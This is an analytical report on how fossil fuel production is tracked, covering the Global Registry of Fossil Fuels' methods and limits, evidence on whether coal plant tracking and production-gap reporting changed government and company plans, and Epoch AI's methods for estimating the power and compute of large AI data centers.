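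Supply-chain emissions come from extracting, processing and transporting the fuel. For oil, the registry uses OPGEE, a Stanford University model that can take up to 60 details about how producers extract crude. But the registry uses only the model's national averages, so two fields in the same country get the same supply-chain emissions per barrel, even if one operator burns off far more waste gas.

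For gas, the developers combine two IEA datasets. One covers 1,155 projects but omits their names, so the developers can't tell which country each project is in. The other gives methane emissions by country. The model adds each country's methane figure to a worldwide range for all other emissions. That range averages 38 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per barrel of oil equivalent, the amount of gas with as much energy as a barrel of oil.

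The result depends on the period the user chooses, because methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down sooner. The registry's method counts a tonne of methane as 28 to 34 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 to 87 tonnes over 20 years. Methane makes up 60% to 80% of the supply-chain total for gas, depending on the period. With other supply-chain emissions at the 38-kilogram average, the total is about 95 kilograms per barrel equivalent over 100 years and 190 over 20. Burning the same gas releases about 340 kilograms. DeSmog's *A Global Database on Fossil Fuel Projects Goes Live* (2022) reports that the registry uses the 20-year measure, but the registry's method includes both.

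Emissions from coal are harder to estimate because its energy content varies so much. The IPCC's range for lignite, a soft brown coal, spans 400%, compared with 18% for crude oil. The developers therefore use GEM's list of more than 2,300 mines, which records the type of coal in each. Each type has nine possible combinations of energy content and emission factor. A computer picks combinations at random, adds up the country's emissions and repeats the process 5,000 times. The registry reports the range of these totals, leaving out the lowest and highest 5%.

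The model estimates methane from coal mines using each mine's depth and type. It leaves out abandoned mines, which can leak methane for years, and the carbon dioxide from operating active mines.

### Saudi Arabia in the registry

The largest source of emissions in the registry at launch was Ghawar, a Saudi oil field, at about 525 million tonnes a year, or more than 1% of the world's current annual carbon dioxide emissions. If the figure covers only burning the oil, the factors above imply production of about 3.9 million barrels a day. In 2019, Aramco gave the field's maximum capacity as 3.8 million barrels a day. The registry's figure is therefore plausible, but it may be closer to the emissions from Ghawar's full capacity than from its usual output.

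The launch report compared Saudi Arabia's total reserves with what it might produce in two scenarios. According to Gas Outlook's *Global fossil fuel database launches in bid to boost transparency*, the country might produce just over half of those reserves by 2050 under business as usual, but would have to leave nearly 70% of them in the ground to reach net zero.

Saudi reserves exceed the net-zero scenario by almost 70 tonnes, while business as usual exceeds it by only about 20. Treating the reserves as a production plan would overstate the Saudi excess more than threefold.

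### Reserves are not plans

Reserves are deposits that companies could extract profitably under current conditions. A reserve figure doesn't include dates, so the same total could be extracted over ten years or over a century. The figure can also shrink when prices fall, even though the fuel is still in the ground.

The best-known result from the registry's launch was a comparison of reserves with the carbon budget. Carbon Tracker and GEM calculated that producing and burning the world's reserves would release more than 3.5 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases, over seven times the budget for 1.5°C. They used the IPCC's budget of 500 billion tonnes from 2020, which gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The same emissions would be more than 23 times the Global Carbon Project's current budget of 150 billion tonnes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the carbon budget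 covers only carbon dioxide while the registry's total includes methane. Correcting this would not change the conclusion, since most of the total comes from burning the fuel.

Coal is a bigger problem. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Emissions and fossil fuel reserves* page reports that US coal reserves would last more than 500 years at the current rate of production, and Australia's 315 years. It adds that experts agree nobody would mine all of these reserves even without an energy transition, so its country comparisons count at most 50 years of coal production.

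The launch figures evidently do not include the 50-year limit. They put US coal reserves at 520 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which is how the United States could exceed the world's carbon budget by itself. With the limit, US coal would come to no more than about 52 billion tonnes, and the country's proven oil and gas reserves are far too small to make up the difference. The United States does hold enough fuel to exceed the budget, but the size of its reserves is almost no guide to how much it intends to extract.

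The registry's oil and gas figures may be too low because they include only proven reserves, the most certain category. In a survey of 2,900 fields, the registry's developers found that totals were on average 40% higher with probable reserves and 70% higher with possible ones. Coal reserves follow a different, less commercial standard, so a total for all three fuels combines a cautious count of oil and gas with a generous count of coal.

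A count of developed reserves comes closer to likely production. Oil Change International counted only existing projects in 2026 and still found that their emissions would be nearly seven times the remaining budget. That multiple is similar to the registry's in 2022, but the total is less than a third of the registry's, at about one trillion tonnes against a budget of around 150 billion.

The registry includes projections, which run to 2040 on the country pages. The developers adapted them to each country from global IEA scenarios, and the website describes them as "purely indicative". They are not the national outlooks that the Production Gap Report collects, so the registry can't show whether a government has raised or lowered its plans.

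The registry's project data come closer to real plans than the national reserve totals do. DeSmog reports that at launch, 21 multinational companies each had projects in the works that would release more than a billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. QatarEnergy had the most, at 7.4 billion tonnes, followed by Gazprom with 6.3 billion. ExxonMobil had 3.1 billion and TotalEnergies 2.5 billion. The project data are also more useful to a campaigner or a lender, because they concern specific companies and projects that someone could still cancel.

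### Criticism of the data and the method

The most obvious objection to the registry is that nobody has verified its reserve figures. The developers admit this in their FAQ and reply that no verified global source exists. Reserve figures are geological and commercial judgments, and governments often have only what companies have told them. The developers argue that commercial databases have the same problem and don't show where their numbers come from. This is a good defense of the registry against its paid competitors, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to use a figure in court, because a figure can be wrong even if its source is known.

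The developers also point to a technical advisory panel whose members have included Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who was a coordinating lead author of the Production Gap Report, and specialists from University College London and several nonprofits. One member worked for GEM, so the panel was not fully independent of the organizations it advised.

The uncertainty ranges have problems too. For oil, the model multiplies the two low factors to get the low end of the range and the two high factors to get the high end. This makes the range too wide unless energy content and emissions per terajoule rise and fall together, because otherwise both are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. For coal, the range may be too narrow. If the model picks values separately for each mine, overestimates for some mines tend to cancel underestimates for others. With 100 mines of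 equal size, the range would be about a tenth as wide as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, which could easily happen when mines in one country produce similar coal.

Even so, India's range is 74%, which the methodology page attributes to the country's reliance on lignite. Lignite is only a few percent of Indian coal production, so either the explanation or the classification of the mines is wrong. The page doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

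JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, raised a different concern in *Global Registry of Fossil Fuels Launched*. It asked whether the method was the best approach when the world is expected to need oil and gas until at least 2050. It also quoted a warning from the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a group of financial institutions, that banks might cut their reported emissions by dropping high-emitting clients that need money to become cleaner. The warning is reasonable for a steelmaker, which can change how it makes steel, but weaker for a coal mine, because most of the emissions come from customers burning the coal. The magazine concluded that the registry might be useful as one tool among several.

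### The registry today

Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources* describes the registry as "actively updated", but the registry shows little sign of recent work. None of its main pages gives a date for the latest data. The main model on the registry's *Data Sets and Downloads* page uses production and reserves data from the launch, and its supply-chain estimates draw on IEA data from 2021. The website's code last changed in December 2022, according to *The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels* on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, though the data could have been updated since then without a code change.

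The home page of the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, titled *Global Registry of Fossil Fuel Reserves and Emissions*, lists 46,741 assets and groups of assets in 89 countries. It also has national totals for 139 countries that produce 99% of the world's fossil fuels. The page now gives coverage of oil projects as 68%, up from 46% at launch, while the coal and gas figures have not changed. But the China page lists the same number of assets and still gives oil coverage as 46%, so the increase may come from a new way of calculating coverage, without any new fields.

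People have continued to use the data. A 2024 report on fossil fuel expansion in Commonwealth countries, listed on the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative's *Research & Publications* page, relied on it. The registry is still a reasonable place to start when looking up the size of a field, but a newer source is needed to find out whether a company still plans to expand it.

Governments do not seem to have taken up the role the campaign wanted for them. The registry's pages don't name any government that reports data to it or verifies its figures, although many of the figures come from official publications. Carbon Tracker presented the project to the UN in its *Submission in Response to the Call for Inputs* (2023), as part of the first Global Stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Governments could consult the submission, but it did not oblige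 them to report anything.

Governments do report similar information through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), whose members disclose what companies pay them, along with data on production, exports and reserves. In 2022, Carbon Tracker combined these payments with the registry's emissions figures for 20 countries. Iraq had collected nearly $100 in taxes per tonne of emissions in 2018 and the United Kingdom just over $5, which suggests that the British treasury would lose much less revenue for each tonne of emissions avoided by leaving fuel in the ground. But the data governments report aren't always recent. In September 2026, EITI was still updating Cameroon's figures for 2018.

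## What fossil fuel tracking has changed

The groups behind the Production Gap Report and the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels want governments and companies to extract less. Publishing numbers can help only if someone learns something useful from them, gains leverage over a producer, and persuades it to change its plan. For example, a pension fund might learn from a database that a company it partly owns is planning a coal mine, threaten to vote against the directors, and get them to drop the mine.

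This can fail at any point. The fund may already have known about the mine, or it may own too few shares to worry the directors. If the company drops the mine because coal prices have fallen, people may wrongly credit the database. Downloads and citations show that people found the data, but not that anyone changed a plan because of it.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

In the transparency chapter of the 2021 Production Gap Report, the Stockholm Environment Institute and its partners argue that disclosure helps policymakers understand the problem and lets more people take part in decisions. It can also push governments and companies to change through market pressure, public shaming or lawsuits. A government that promises to cut emissions while licensing new oil fields may find the contradiction harder to defend once both plans are public.

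Much of the information needed for tracking was missing in 2021. The institutes wanted governments to publish their licensing, subsidies, production plans and the assumptions behind those plans, and the production levels that their climate targets imply. They wanted companies to disclose their investment plans and the emissions from burning what they sell. State-owned oil companies left a particularly large gap. They produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, but more than half of the 71 companies in one database had not published their total capital spending for 2019.

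Under the Paris Agreement, governments already submit climate pledges, long-term strategies and, since 2024, progress reports every two years. The chapter proposes that they include fossil fuel production in any of these. The institutes also suggest a dedicated platform where governments would report production plans and review each other's, much like the registry that campaigners had proposed.

They want governments to publish each new project's expected output and lifetime, the capital invested and the prices the developer assumed. The price assumptions would be especially useful to a lender. If a company approved an oil field assuming $80 a barrel, and strong climate policy would bring the price down to $50, the lender could check whether the field would still repay its loan.

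The chapter explains what to publish better than it shows that publication works. It cites academic studies for the claim that countries tend to be more willing to raise their ambitions when other countries verify their performance. But it also cites research finding that few World Trade Organization members report the subsidies they are required to, and that the organization's reviews rarely lead to questions. Voluntary schemes have also had low participation, and the institutes warn that such schemes can pre-empt stricter regulation.

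This evidence suggests that disclosure is more likely to change conduct if it is compulsory and someone with power checks the results. The publishers of the Production Gap Report and the registry can't require producers to report, and they can't penalize those that plan too much production.

### A list of every coal plant

Campaigners can use a list of individual facilities to find out who owns each one and which permit it needs next. Global Energy Monitor (GEM), which helped develop the registry, has kept such a list of coal-fired power stations since 2015. This list is probably the closest fossil fuel precedent for a public list of planned data centers, though it measures planned capacity to burn coal rather than planned extraction.

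Global Energy Monitor's *Global Coal Plant Tracker* includes every known generating unit of at least 30 megawatts, including units that developers have proposed since 2010 and never built. Researchers update it each January and July from government data, company reports, news stories, local organizations and people near the sites. Each power station has a wiki page with footnotes, so a reader can check where a claim came from. The researchers give every unit a status:

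| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Announced | The plant appears in a company or government plan, but nobody has applied for permits or sought land, coal or financing |
| Pre-permit | The developer has taken a concrete step, such as applying for an environmental permit or acquiring land |
| Permitted | The developer has all its environmental approvals but has not started building |
| Construction | Workers have started pouring concrete or laying foundations |
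| Shelved | The project has shown no activity for two years, or its backers have put it on hold |
| Cancelled | The backers have announced a cancellation, the project has disappeared from planning documents, or four years have passed without activity |
| Operating | The plant has entered commercial operation |

Two other categories cover plants that are idle or permanently closed. A ceremonial foundation stone or a cleared site doesn't count as construction, because neither always leads to a power station. The researchers check satellite images where they can. They also adapt the definitions to local procedures. In China, for example, a project reaches the pre-permit stage when the developer completes a feasibility study.

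GEM uses the time limits because developers often abandon projects without announcing it. Suppose a company announces a plant in January 2020 and loses interest that spring. If nothing else happens, GEM lists the plant as announced until January 2022, as shelved until January 2024, and as cancelled after that. A fall in planned capacity can therefore reflect decisions developers made years earlier. Developers also revive old projects, and GEM counts these together with new proposals.

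### Planned coal capacity since 2015

GEM's usual measure of planned capacity, "under development", includes plants that are announced, pre-permit, permitted or under construction. In 2015 it was 1,496 gigawatts (GW), nearly enough to double the world's coal fleet, according to the research group Systems Change Lab. By 2023 it had fallen to 578 GW.

It has since risen again. Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026) gives 633 GW for 2024 and 710 GW for 2025, and the tracker's July 2026 release gives about 760 GW. Almost all of the recent growth is in two countries.

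| Date | World (GW) | China and India (GW) | All other countries (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,496 | 1,050 | 446 |
| 2023 | 578 | 485 | 93 |
| Mid-2026 | about 760 | about 670 | about 90 |

The 2026 split uses the 88% share for China and India at the end of June, from *New data insights* (Hummer, 2026). Outside those two countries, planned capacity has fallen by about 80% since 2015. The number of countries developing coal power fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2026, and 15 of those 32 have only one or two power stations in development.

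Some accounts leave out plants under construction, so their totals are lower and fall more steeply. Carbon Brief's *Nearly 60 countries have dramatically cut plans to build coal plants* reports that capacity that had not reached construction fell 70%, from 1,179 GW in 2015 to 355 GW in 2024. Sierra Club's *Global Coal Plant Capacity Under Development Shrank 13% in 2021* (2022) had reported a larger drop, 77%, a few years earlier.

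The coal fleet kept growing even as planned capacity fell. Operating capacity was 13% higher in 2024 than in 2015, and developers added another 97.4 GW in 2025, the second-highest annual total on record. Yet coal plants worldwide generated 0.6% less electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because wind and solar met most or all of the new demand in China and India. Planned capacity is therefore an imperfect guide to future emissions, even when GEM counts it correctly.

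Frequent updates let outsiders notice reversals that a report published every two years would miss. Türkiye had more than 70 proposed coal plants in 2015 and only one by early 2026. That project's environmental approval fell through in July, which would have left the country with none. But according to Hummer, a developer had started planning in June to expand another power station by 1 GW.

### Why so many projects disappeared

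By 2023, developers had cancelled or suspended 56% of the plants that were in development in 2015. Another 31% had opened, and the rest were still in development. Systems Change Lab attributes the cancellations largely to cheaper wind and solar power, government policy on climate and air pollution, and public lenders' withdrawal from coal. Many of the proposals had never been firm, it adds, so some would have been dropped even if nobody had opposed them.

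In China, the central government had recently given provinces more control over permits, and provincial officials were three times as likely to approve a coal plant. Beijing then restricted new projects, and the resulting cancellations and suspensions more than halved the number of plants in the pipeline. In 2016, India's power ministry said the country needed no new capacity, and investors were already leaving projects that made little financial sense. India's planned capacity fell by two thirds between 2015 and 2018.

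Vietnam's plans changed for a different mix of reasons. In 2017 and 2018, the government guaranteed high prices for solar and wind power, and annual installations rose from less than 0.2 GW to more than 5 GW by 2019. Meanwhile, coal developers faced long construction times, public opposition and a shortage of money. China, the largest public lender to Vietnam's coal plants, promised in 2021 to stop financing coal plants abroad.

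Systems Change Lab took its capacity figures from Global Energy Monitor (GEM) but doesn't list tracking among the causes. Tracking could still have helped with some of them. It probably mattered least to governments, which already knew what they had permitted, and more to people trying to influence lenders, who need to know which plants are looking for money. In GEM's *Who uses GEM research*, one user reports that GEM's separate data on project finance helped them choose priority countries for a coal retirement project. This doesn't show that any plant closed because of the data.

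Measuring the tracker's effect would be difficult even with better records. GEM began collecting data in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement and shortly before India's ministry turned against new plants, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the three influences. The tracker also includes every known plant above the size limit, which leaves no good comparison group. A researcher could compare plants where local groups used the data with similar plants where nobody did, but the groups may have chosen plants that already looked easy to stop.

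Global Energy Monitor says in *Our impact* that it measures its influence partly through downloads, website visitors and citations, but acknowledges that it can't follow every use of its data from start to finish. It names Indonesia's Just Energy Transition Partnership, in which richer countries offered money for a move away from coal, as one plan that relied on its data.

Indonesia also shows that such use may change little. Its coal fleet grew by 7% in 2025, and a quarter of the increase supplies nickel and aluminum plants. The government's latest electricity plan, from May 2025, adds coal plants to the grid and lowers renewable energy targets, according to Global Energy Monitor.

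China's experience suggests that the prospect of a limit can temporarily increase planned supply. Developers there proposed or revived a record 161.7 GW of coal power in 2025. GEM thinks they may have been rushing to get projects through before the government imposed restrictions tied to its targets for peaking coal use and emissions. The tracker didn't cause the rush, but some developers will probably respond the same way to a campaign for a future cap.

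### Britain's licensing test

The British government came close to using the production gap in its rules for new oil and gas licenses. In 2021 it announced a "climate compatibility checkpoint" to assess whether future licensing rounds fitted the country's climate goals. Its paper *Designing a Climate Compatibility Checkpoint for Future Oil and Gas Licensing* proposed six possible tests, and the sixth was "consideration of the 'global production gap'".

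The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, supported a strict checkpoint. In a February 2022 letter to the responsible minister, *Climate Compatibility of New Oil and Gas Fields*, it cited the Production Gap Report as evidence that governments were planning to extract more than their own climate pledges allowed. It also said it saw a role for limits on extraction alongside policies to reduce demand.

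British officials had already noticed the problem of national shares. CMS Law-Now's *BEIS Consults on New Climate Compatibility Checkpoint* (2022) quotes them as saying that people disagreed about how much a single country could produce under a 1.5°C limit. Some wanted Britain to stop producing immediately, some wanted it to match the global rate of decline, and others preferred something in between. If world production had to fall by 30%, these positions would require Britain to cut by between 30% and 100%, and the Production Gap Report offers no way to choose between them.

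The consultation drew 55,640 responses, but the final design, published in September 2022, left out the production gap. The Conversation's *Climate change* reports that the government also dropped the tests on emissions from burning the fuel and on investment in cleaner technology. According to Carbon Brief's *Can new UK oil and gas licences ever be climate compatible*, the remaining checkpoint considered only the climate impact of drilling operations in the North Sea.

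The checkpoint doesn't seem to have been hard to pass. The first licensing round to use it began awarding licenses in 2023, and all 27 in the first batch and 24 in the second complied, according to the Smith School's *Paving the way to net zero* (2024). The government was later asked in Parliament about adding global gas production to the checkpoint and replied that it had no plans to revisit the design, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

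The production gap had reached the right audience before officials settled the rules, but it didn't affect any license. The lack of an agreed national share probably made the test easier to reject, though a government that wanted new licenses had reason to reject it anyway.

### A citation in the Supreme Court

British campaigners had more success in court. Sarah Finch, acting for a local campaign group, challenged the planning permission that Surrey County Council had given a company to produce oil at a site in the south of England. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the permission was unlawful because the project's environmental assessment ignored the emissions from burning the oil, according to Climate Case Chart's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council*.

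The majority judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* cites the 2019 Production Gap Report in its second paragraph to answer the argument that other producers will replace any oil left in the ground. Drawing on economic studies, the report estimated that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, with other producers making up the rest. The judgment does not cite the report for the size of the production gap.

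The citation supported the court's reasoning, but the decision rested on two other points. Both sides had agreed that customers would burn all the oil from the project, and the majority concluded that the resulting emissions were an effect of the project that the council had to assess. The court could easily have reached the same result without the Production Gap Report, so the citation alone does not make the ruling a success for tracking.

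The ruling is better evidence for compulsory disclosure. A council can still approve new oil wells after assessing all their emissions. But the developer needs a lawful assessment to get permission, so opponents can challenge a project whose assessment leaves out important information. No law makes a project depend on an entry in the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels.

### Investors and national pledges

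When the registry opened in 2022, Eric Christian Pedersen, the head of responsible investments at Nordea Asset Management, called the data "an enormous help". He told Hart Energy that it would help his firm decide which companies to engage with and identify those most at risk of owning assets that become worthless. Shareholders have more leverage over an oil company than most users of the registry do. But Pedersen was describing how he expected to use the registry, so his comments don't show that any company had changed its plans.

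Tracking's influence on UN negotiations is just as hard to establish. Carbon Tracker's submission to the Global Stocktake came before the COP28 agreement to transition away from fossil fuels, but negotiators had many other sources, and some governments had wanted such an agreement for years.

By July 2021, eight parties to the Paris Agreement, including the European Union, had put measures to restrict or discourage fossil fuel production in their pledges or long-term strategies, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute. That was six more than in 2019, when the first Production Gap Report came out. Of the 56 new and updated pledges from producing countries, 34 mentioned fossil fuel production, but many of these described plans to maintain or increase it. The parties with restrictions also produced much less fossil fuel than those planning to continue or expand production.

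### The gap has grown

The production gap grew to 120% in 2025, as 11 of the 20 profiled countries raised their near-term plans for at least one fuel. This is the most obvious evidence that tracking has not worked. All 20 countries still provide substantial financial and policy support for production, and the Stockholm Environment Institute finds that the cost of government support for fossil fuels remains near a record high.

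This doesn't prove that tracking failed, because nobody knows what governments would have planned without it. Without publication, the gap might have reached 130%, or it might have reached 120% anyway, and the published figures would be the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, supporters of tracking can't assume that it caused the fall in planned coal power since 2015. Cheaper renewables and government policy explain much of that fall.

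The record makes it unlikely that tracking had a large effect. If publication strongly discouraged new production, even stronger pressures must have offset it. There were certainly some such pressures. Power shortages in China led provincial governments to approve many coal plants in 2022 and 2023, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made many governments more worried about energy supplies. Tracking may have had some influence, but governments seem to have given much more weight to securing their energy supplies.

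A worldwide total is also a poor test of tracking, which may work only in certain places. Foreign investors and campaigners have little influence over China's state-owned mines, for example. Tracking is more likely to have an effect where opponents can go to court, vote out a government or put pressure on a lender. Several successes in such places could go unnoticed in a global total that depends so heavily on Chinese coal.

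Six countries are now developing net-zero production scenarios, up from four. This is close to what the institutes asked for in 2021. The Production Gap Report may have encouraged these countries, but a government with a net-zero target has its own reasons to work out what the target means for its oil fields. Developing a scenario also doesn't commit a government to producing less. A ministry's refusal to license a project because it didn't fit the scenario would be stronger evidence of change.

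## Epoch AI's database of large data centers

Governments don't publish outlooks for compute like the ones the Production Gap Report collects for coal, oil and gas. The closest public substitute is a database that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, compiles largely from satellite images and local permits. The institute launched it as the Frontier Data Centers Hub on November 4, 2025. Anyone can download the data and reuse it with credit.

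According to Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the hub is meant to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand how much companies are building. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* adds that construction gives early, concrete signs of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. The launch post doesn't argue for building less, whereas the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels began as a project of a campaign to phase out production.

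The hub covered 13 sites at launch, all in the United States. It covered 86 by mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 99 by the end of November. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the combined capacity of the 99 sites at 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the power available to chips, servers, networking and storage. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

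### Finding a site

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they run AI chips, are close together (usually less than 10 kilometers apart) and share a chip owner or a facility operator. Most searches begin with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's list. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers found an Amazon site after reading that the company had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. Researchers also find some sites by accident. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking nearby for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

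From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Trucks and loading areas around the edges of a large building suggest a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are taken often enough to show when a developer clears land and puts up walls, but they are too coarse to show fans. To count the fans, the researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one image of a five-square-kilometer campus might cost from $75 to well over $1,000. A small nonprofit can afford that for dozens of sites.

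Permits provide details that the images can't show, especially about the later phases of a project. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air quality permit for them. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Developers often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators are a useful guide to its capacity. At the largest AI sites, though, backup power increasingly falls well short of peak demand, so the researchers compare it with other evidence.

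Companies disclose some details themselves. Oracle has reported progress at a Texas site to investors, and SpaceX gave chip counts for a Memphis site in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. The researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then apply two formulas:

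IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

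One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. This estimate can be checked against a permit for the building, which states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute corresponds to one cooling tower "ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which differs from the model's estimate by less than 1%.

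The permit confirms the building's cooling capacity but not the equipment inside. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power. With the default peak PUE for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve about 175 to 210 MW of IT equipment.

### From megawatts to chips

Three more formulas turn IT power into compute:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

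Performance = chip quantity × FLOP per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in each server, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers. The last divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because it believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

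OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because companies have disclosed enough to check the result. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion construction program involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings of 103 MW each, filled with Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Nvidia rates the B200 at up to 1,200 watts in the type of server installed there, and the two overheads together multiply that by 1.74.

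| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 8 buildings × 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Power per chip, with overheads | 1,200 W × 1.74 | 2,088 W |
| Chips | 824 MW ÷ 2,088 W | about 395,000 |
| Performance | 395,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.97 × 10²¹ operations per second |
| H100-equivalents | 1.97 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | about 1.0 million |

The published figure, 1.019 million, is slightly higher because the researchers didn't have to infer the number of chips from power. Crusoe, the company that built the site, had disclosed about 50,000 chips per building, and the hub's records work out at 50,400. Without that disclosure, the power calculation would have been off by only about 2%.

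The researchers inferred which buildings have B300s partly from slightly larger cooling units. A mistake in that inference would not change the total, because the hub lists the same 8-bit speed for both chips.

Epoch AI also estimates that data centers cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networks, and the rest for land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment. The estimated total for Abilene is about $31 billion.

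Deciding when a building starts operating takes more guesswork. The researchers concluded that Abilene's first building was running in September 2025 partly because the cars outside it were neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with 618 MW were ready. Nobody has announced that the last two are ready, but the hub lists them as operating from November 1, and they make up a quarter of Abilene's "current" capacity. The researchers chose that date because Building 8 looked in March about as complete as Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened.

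A similar judgment had been wrong in the spring. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle said 200 MW was operating, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its estimated opening date for the other two buildings it had counted to late May.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 500 MW, the true capacity is probably between about 360 and 700 MW. This is precise enough to distinguish a very large site from an ordinary one, but not to rank the largest sites. For example, Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, has the highest estimate in the database at 1,246 MW, only 20% more than the next site.

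Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

The largest error the researchers describe came from mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Cooling towers evaporate water and remove far more heat for their size, so applying the formula for them gave 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW as operating, about a quarter of that figure. The researchers caught the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that made a site look 50% too big would be harder to notice.

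Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them. For the Indiana site covered in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the researchers use other clues, including a rule of thumb that a building opens about five months after workers finish the roof. The method has had one good check, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. That is roughly what seven buildings would hold, and the hub listed seven as operating there at the time.

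Compute is harder to estimate than power because the estimate also depends on which chips a data center uses. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the database, includes a revision from November 6, 2026, that cut the compute estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but the power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had previously listed only one type of Huawei chip there, and now assumed a mixture that included older Huawei chips and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China.

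The figures for other sites show how poorly power alone would serve as a measure of compute:

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
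| Wuhu | Huawei and Nvidia mixture | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and the figures for Wuhu suggest that a megawatt in China may provide much less computing than one in Texas. A cap on data center power would therefore limit computing more for companies with inefficient chips than for their competitors.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images show little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, replies that the images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The reply's author had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so the reply is not entirely independent. Heim and Pilz seem right about chip type but too pessimistic about power, at least where the cooling equipment is visible.

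The launch forecasts provide another test. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. The last column below comes from later records of IT power, converted to total facility power with the default peak PUE.

| Site | Forecast | When it reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
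| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | Not by the end of November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by the end of November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026, if all eight buildings are running |

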